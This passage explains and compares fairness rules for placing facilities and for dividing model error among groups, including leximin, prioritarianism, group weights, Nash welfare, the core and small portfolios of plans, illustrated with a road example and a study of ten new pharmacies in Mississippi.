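| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 20.1% |

Leximin chooses model 1 because C's error is 0.1 points lower. Few test sets are large enough to measure such a difference reliably, but it determines whether B's error is 19% or 8%. In a second paper, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), Diana and colleagues proposed an approximate form of leximin that avoids this instability.

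Even with perfect measurement, many people would object to model 1 because it raises B's error by 11 points to reduce C's by a tenth of a point. Under minimax and leximin, any gain for the worst-off group outweighs any loss to a better-off group.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of giving priority to the worst-off. He argued that people choosing their society's principles without knowing their own place in it would protect themselves against the worst position. His argument concerned a society's basic institutions, where the worst position might be intolerable. It is much less persuasive when the worst-off group travels 2 km instead of 1.9 km. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, but argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the best average, which on the road means the least total distance.

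Derek Parfit described a position between these two, now called prioritarianism. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh it. A prioritarian could choose model 2. Prioritarians also have no reason to level down, because they care about how well off each person is rather than the gaps between people.

Another approach, associated with Thomas Nagel, compares individuals' claims. A person's claim is stronger the worse off they are and the more they stand to gain. People in B have a strong claim to model 2, while people in C have only a very weak claim to model 1.

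This approach can also support leximin's plan on the road. Compared with sites at 0 and 10, leximin's sites at 2 and 10 shorten the trip by 2 km for each of B's 20 people and lengthen it by 2 km for each of A's 100, adding 160 km of travel in total. Because B's people start out further away, each has a stronger claim to the 2 km than anyone in A. Philosophers disagree about whether 100 weaker claims can add up to outweigh 20 stronger ones. Alex Voorhoeve has argued that they can if they are close enough in strength to the stronger ones. On his view, no number of slightly longer trips could outweigh saving a life, but 100 could outweigh 20 others.

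As a compromise, a planner can use Diana and colleagues' algorithms to cap every group's error and minimise the overall error within that limit. With a limit of 20.1%, both models would qualify, and model 2 has the lower overall error.

### Group weights

A planner who wants to favour some groups without giving any of them absolute priority can minimise

w₁a + w₂b + w₃c,

where a, b and c are the average distances for A, B and C, and the weights say how much each group's distance matters. On the road, one of three plans is always best:

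- sites at 4 and 10, which make A travel 4 km and cost 4w₁;
- sites at 0 and 10, which make B travel 4 km and cost 4w₂;
- sites at 0 and 4, which make C travel 6 km and cost 6w₃.

If the groups are weighted by population, the weighted losses are 400 for A, 80 for B and 60 for C, so C has to travel because its loss is smallest. If A has a weight of 1 and B and C each have a weight of 2, the losses are 4, 8 and 12, so A has to travel. Between B and C, C has to travel whenever its weight is less than two-thirds of B's.

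Weights therefore settle conflicts between disadvantaged groups directly, and they never cause a needless loss as long as they are all positive. Every rule that adds up outcomes uses some weights, and ordinary k-median implicitly weights groups by population size. The best argument for setting weights explicitly is that a town can publish them, so residents can debate them.

But few people could say whether C should count 1.5 or 1.6 times as much as B, and small differences in the weights can have large effects. B travels all 4 km if A's weight is slightly above B's, and A does if it is slightly below. Having each travel 2 km is optimal only if the weights are exactly equal, and then every other division of the 4 km is equally good.

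Weighting groups by rank avoids naming which ones to favour. The highest weight goes to whichever group is worst off under a plan, the next highest to the second worst-off, and so on. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023) study such rules, which include the plain sum and minimax, in *Balancing Notions of Equity*. In the road example, any weights that strictly decrease from the worst-off group to the best-off select the same plan as leximin.

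*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets people with different interests assign weights to eight fairness measures rather than to groups. These weights can help settle how much parity should matter compared with accuracy, but they don't determine whether B or C should get the nearer site.

### Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the product of the groups' utilities. In the road example, we can define each group's utility as 10 minus its average distance.

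| Sites | Utilities of A, B and C | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 400 |
| 0 and 7 | 10, 7, 7 | 490 |
| 2 and 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 512 |
| 4 and 10 | 6, 10, 10 | 600 |
| 2 and 10 | 8, 8, 10 | 640 |

Nash welfare selects the plan with the highest product of utilities, which here is also leximin's plan. The product depends on percentage changes in utility, so a kilometre counts for more when a group has little utility left. Under Nash welfare, unlike leximin, a large gain for a better-off group can outweigh a small loss to the worst-off. When all utilities are positive, Nash welfare never causes a needless loss, because raising any one utility raises the product.

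One argument for Nash welfare is that nobody has to compare the groups' units of utility. Doubling all of B's utilities doubles the product for every plan, so the ranking of plans stays the same. But someone still has to decide what counts as zero utility. In the earlier example of 30 housing places for three groups of 30 households, Nash welfare gives all the places to B if utility is the number of households housed, but gives each group 10 if utility is the number of additional households housed compared with having no places.

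Someone must also decide whether to multiply utilities across groups or across people. Multiplying across all 130 people on the road raises A's utility to the 100th power, B's to the 20th and C's to the 10th. The best sites are then at 0 and about 4.7 km, and C travels 5.3 km.

### Proportional fairness and the core

Under proportional fairness, with 130 people and two sites, any 65 people can claim a site if it would make all of them better off. Group A is large enough to claim one at kilometre 0. The leximin plan makes A travel 2 km, so it is not proportionally fair.

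B and C have only 30 people between them, which is too few to claim a site. Once A has its site, any location for the second one is proportionally fair. Both sites could be at kilometre 0, with B travelling 4 km and C 10 km. So the rule doesn't determine whether to favour B or C, and it permits needless losses. A planner can use minimax to choose among the proportionally fair plans, which puts the sites at kilometres 0 and 7.

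This rule is a version of the core, an idea from economics. A plan is in the core if no set of people could use their proportional share of the resources to make all of them better off. With three sites, for example, two-thirds of the population could claim two of them. In clustering, we only need to check claims to one site, because if a set of people could all do better with two new sites, at least half of them would prefer the same one, and that half would be large enough to claim it alone.

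Under the core, people are entitled to a share of the town's resources, and A's members would lose theirs if a much smaller group could move both sites away from them. The core also protects sets of people whom no official has listed as a group. But a disadvantaged group that is small or spread out gets no protection. B could claim a site on its own only if the town had at least seven sites, and C only if it had at least 13.

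Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019) introduced neighbourhood fairness in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*. For n people and k sites, the rule requires each person to have a site within the circle around their home containing the nearest n/k people, the average number per site. The circle is small in a city and large in the countryside, which reflects the distances people there are used to travelling.

On the road, the circles have radii of 0 km for A, 4 km for B and 10 km for C. One site at kilometre 0 meets all three groups' expectations, so the second site could go anywhere. C's radius is so large because C is small and lives far from everyone else. If past discrimination had pushed a group to the edge of a town, the rule would treat the resulting distance as reasonable.

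Sometimes no placement of sites keeps the promise exactly. For example, three villages that are far apart might share four sites, with four people in each village living at the corners of a square 1 km wide. Each person's circle must contain three people, so its radius is 1 km. But two villages get only one site each, and if that site is at someone's home, the person at the opposite corner lives 1.4 km away. If each village is home to a different disadvantaged group, the rule doesn't determine which one should get the extra site. Jung and colleagues give an algorithm that always places a site within twice each person's radius. In tests on addresses in two American counties, a refined version also divided people more evenly among the sites than standard clustering did.

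### No group below its present outcome

A town could also require that no remedy leave a disadvantaged group worse off than it is today. Suppose the sites are at 0 and 4, so that only C has to travel. To protect B, the town must keep the site at 4. It can still help C by moving the other site from 0 to 10, but then A has to travel 4 km. If A is also disadvantaged, the town must keep the site at 0 as well, so it can't help C.

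When the number of places is fixed, the rule blocks every transfer between the groups it protects. It would therefore block any division of India's Scheduled Caste quota that took places from the most successful castes, even if they had won those places because the other castes faced worse discrimination.

There are still good reasons for the rule. People plan around the services they have, so losing one can be worse than never having had it. A disadvantaged group also has reason to distrust a government that provides each remedy by taking from whichever group is easiest to overrule. If officials can't take from disadvantaged groups, they have to look for other solutions, such as adding sites or asking more of advantaged groups.

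The rule is easier to accept as a first test than as an absolute ban. A town could look first for a plan that helps C without making B worse off, and allow a loss to B only if no such plan exists. It would still need another rule to decide how large that loss may be. It would also need to define the baseline carefully, because "today" might mean the day before a remedy or the situation ten years earlier, before officials closed C's clinic.

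Protecting group averages still allows some members to lose. Protecting every individual, by capping each person's distance at the length of their present trip, is harder. *Individually Fair Facility Location* (Dabas, Khuller and Maiti, 2026) studies how to choose sites at low cost when everyone has a maximum distance. It proves that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can always keep the cost within a constant multiple of the lowest possible, even if everyone may travel up to twice their limit. The paper's algorithm keeps the cost to at most 1.725 times the lowest possible but may let people travel up to three times their limit.

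The algorithm did much better on real data, where it kept more than 99.8% of people within their limits and nobody travelled more than 1.5 times their limit. A simple greedy method respected every limit, and its cost was only 1.4% above a lower bound on the best cost. So in practice, finding low-cost sites may be a smaller obstacle than the lack of any plan that helps one group and respects everyone's limits.

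### A shortlist when nobody agrees on a rule

Officials who disagree about which rule to use may still be able to agree on a plan. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) propose giving them a portfolio, a short list of plans that includes a nearly optimal one for each rule in a chosen family. With a 15% tolerance, the list has a plan for each rule in the family whose result under that rule is within 15% of the best possible.

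One such family combines the outcomes h₁, …, h_N of N groups as

(h₁ᵖ + h₂ᵖ + … + h_Nᵖ)^(1/p),

where p is at least 1 and lower is better. At p = 1 this is the sum of the group outcomes. As p grows, the worst-off groups count for more, and in the limit (p = ∞) the rule is minimax. The portfolio is built up as follows:

1. Find the best plan for p = 1.
2. Increase p until the best achievable value has fallen by a factor of 1 + ε, where ε is the tolerance, and add the best plan for that p.
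3. Repeat until p reaches infinity, and add the minimax plan.

For any given plan, the value of the formula never rises as p increases. A plan that was best at one step therefore stays within a factor of 1 + ε of the best until the next step. The best value can't fall by more than a factor of N in total, because the sum of N numbers is at most N times the largest. The number of plans is therefore at most about

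1 + log N / log(1 + ε).

With 16 groups and a tolerance of 15%, the limit is about 21 plans, and with 160 groups it is about 37.

A portfolio that covers every possible set of group weights may have to be much larger. With three groups, a tolerance of 10% and no outcome more than ten times another, the guaranteed upper limit is about two million plans. This limit grows exponentially with the number of groups, and Gupta and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

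Individual problems can need far fewer plans. In the road example, the three plans listed under group weights cover every possible set of weights, but each puts the whole burden on one group, so none is a compromise. For rules that combine the groups' average distances with the formula above, leximin's plan is optimal for every p, so a portfolio containing only that plan would satisfy the definition. Officials would then never see the plan with sites at 0 and 7. A portfolio may be short only because the rules in the family are similar.

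### Ten new pharmacies in Mississippi

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a proposal to add ten pharmacies in Mississippi to the 206 that three large chains already run. They count a small census area as a medical desert if more than 20% of its residents are poor and the nearest of these pharmacies is more than 2 miles away in a town or more than 10 miles away in the countryside. Mississippi has 348 such areas, and 61% of them are majority-Black, compared with 35% of all census areas in the state.

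The new pharmacies were allowed to lose money, but their combined losses could not exceed a set fraction of the revenue from all customers. There were 16 groups, defined by congressional district, whether an area was urban or rural, and whether it was poor. An urban kilometre counted five times as much as a rural one because fewer people in towns have cars.

Four plans were enough with losses capped at 2% and a tolerance of 15%. The table shows how much each plan reduces the average distance for seven of the eight poor groups. The eighth group, in the towns of district 1, gains nothing under any plan.

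| Group | p = 1 | p = 5.4 | p = 13.5 | Minimax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rural, district 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Rural, district 2 | 12% | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Rural, district 3 | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Rural, district 4 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Urban, district 2 | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Urban, district 3 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Urban, district 4 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
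| Medical deserts removed, whole state | 51 | 47 | 43 | 46 |

All the plans only add pharmacies, so no group loses compared with today, and the conflict is over who gains. Poor rural residents of district 4 get 14% closer to a pharmacy under the first plan and almost no closer under minimax, while those in district 2 do better under minimax. The first three plans are on the frontier because the formula with a finite p always improves when one group gains and no other loses. So with ten pharmacies and the same cap on losses, no plan could do better than the first for district 2 without leaving some other group worse off than under the first.

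None of the four plans removes any of the 47 medical deserts in district 1. Residents there would have good reason to reject all four and ask for a different family of rules or different groups. Race was not used to define the groups, so the method did not directly protect Black residents as a group. Even so, 70% to 80% of the deserts removed under each plan were in majority-Black areas.

Gupta and colleagues found the exact best plan for each rule, which may be impossible for larger problems. They also give a fast approximate algorithm, but its guarantee is weak when losses must be small. With a 2% cap on losses, it guarantees only a result within 1,000 times the optimum, and losses may slightly exceed 4%. For a state-sized problem like this one, solving each rule exactly is much better.
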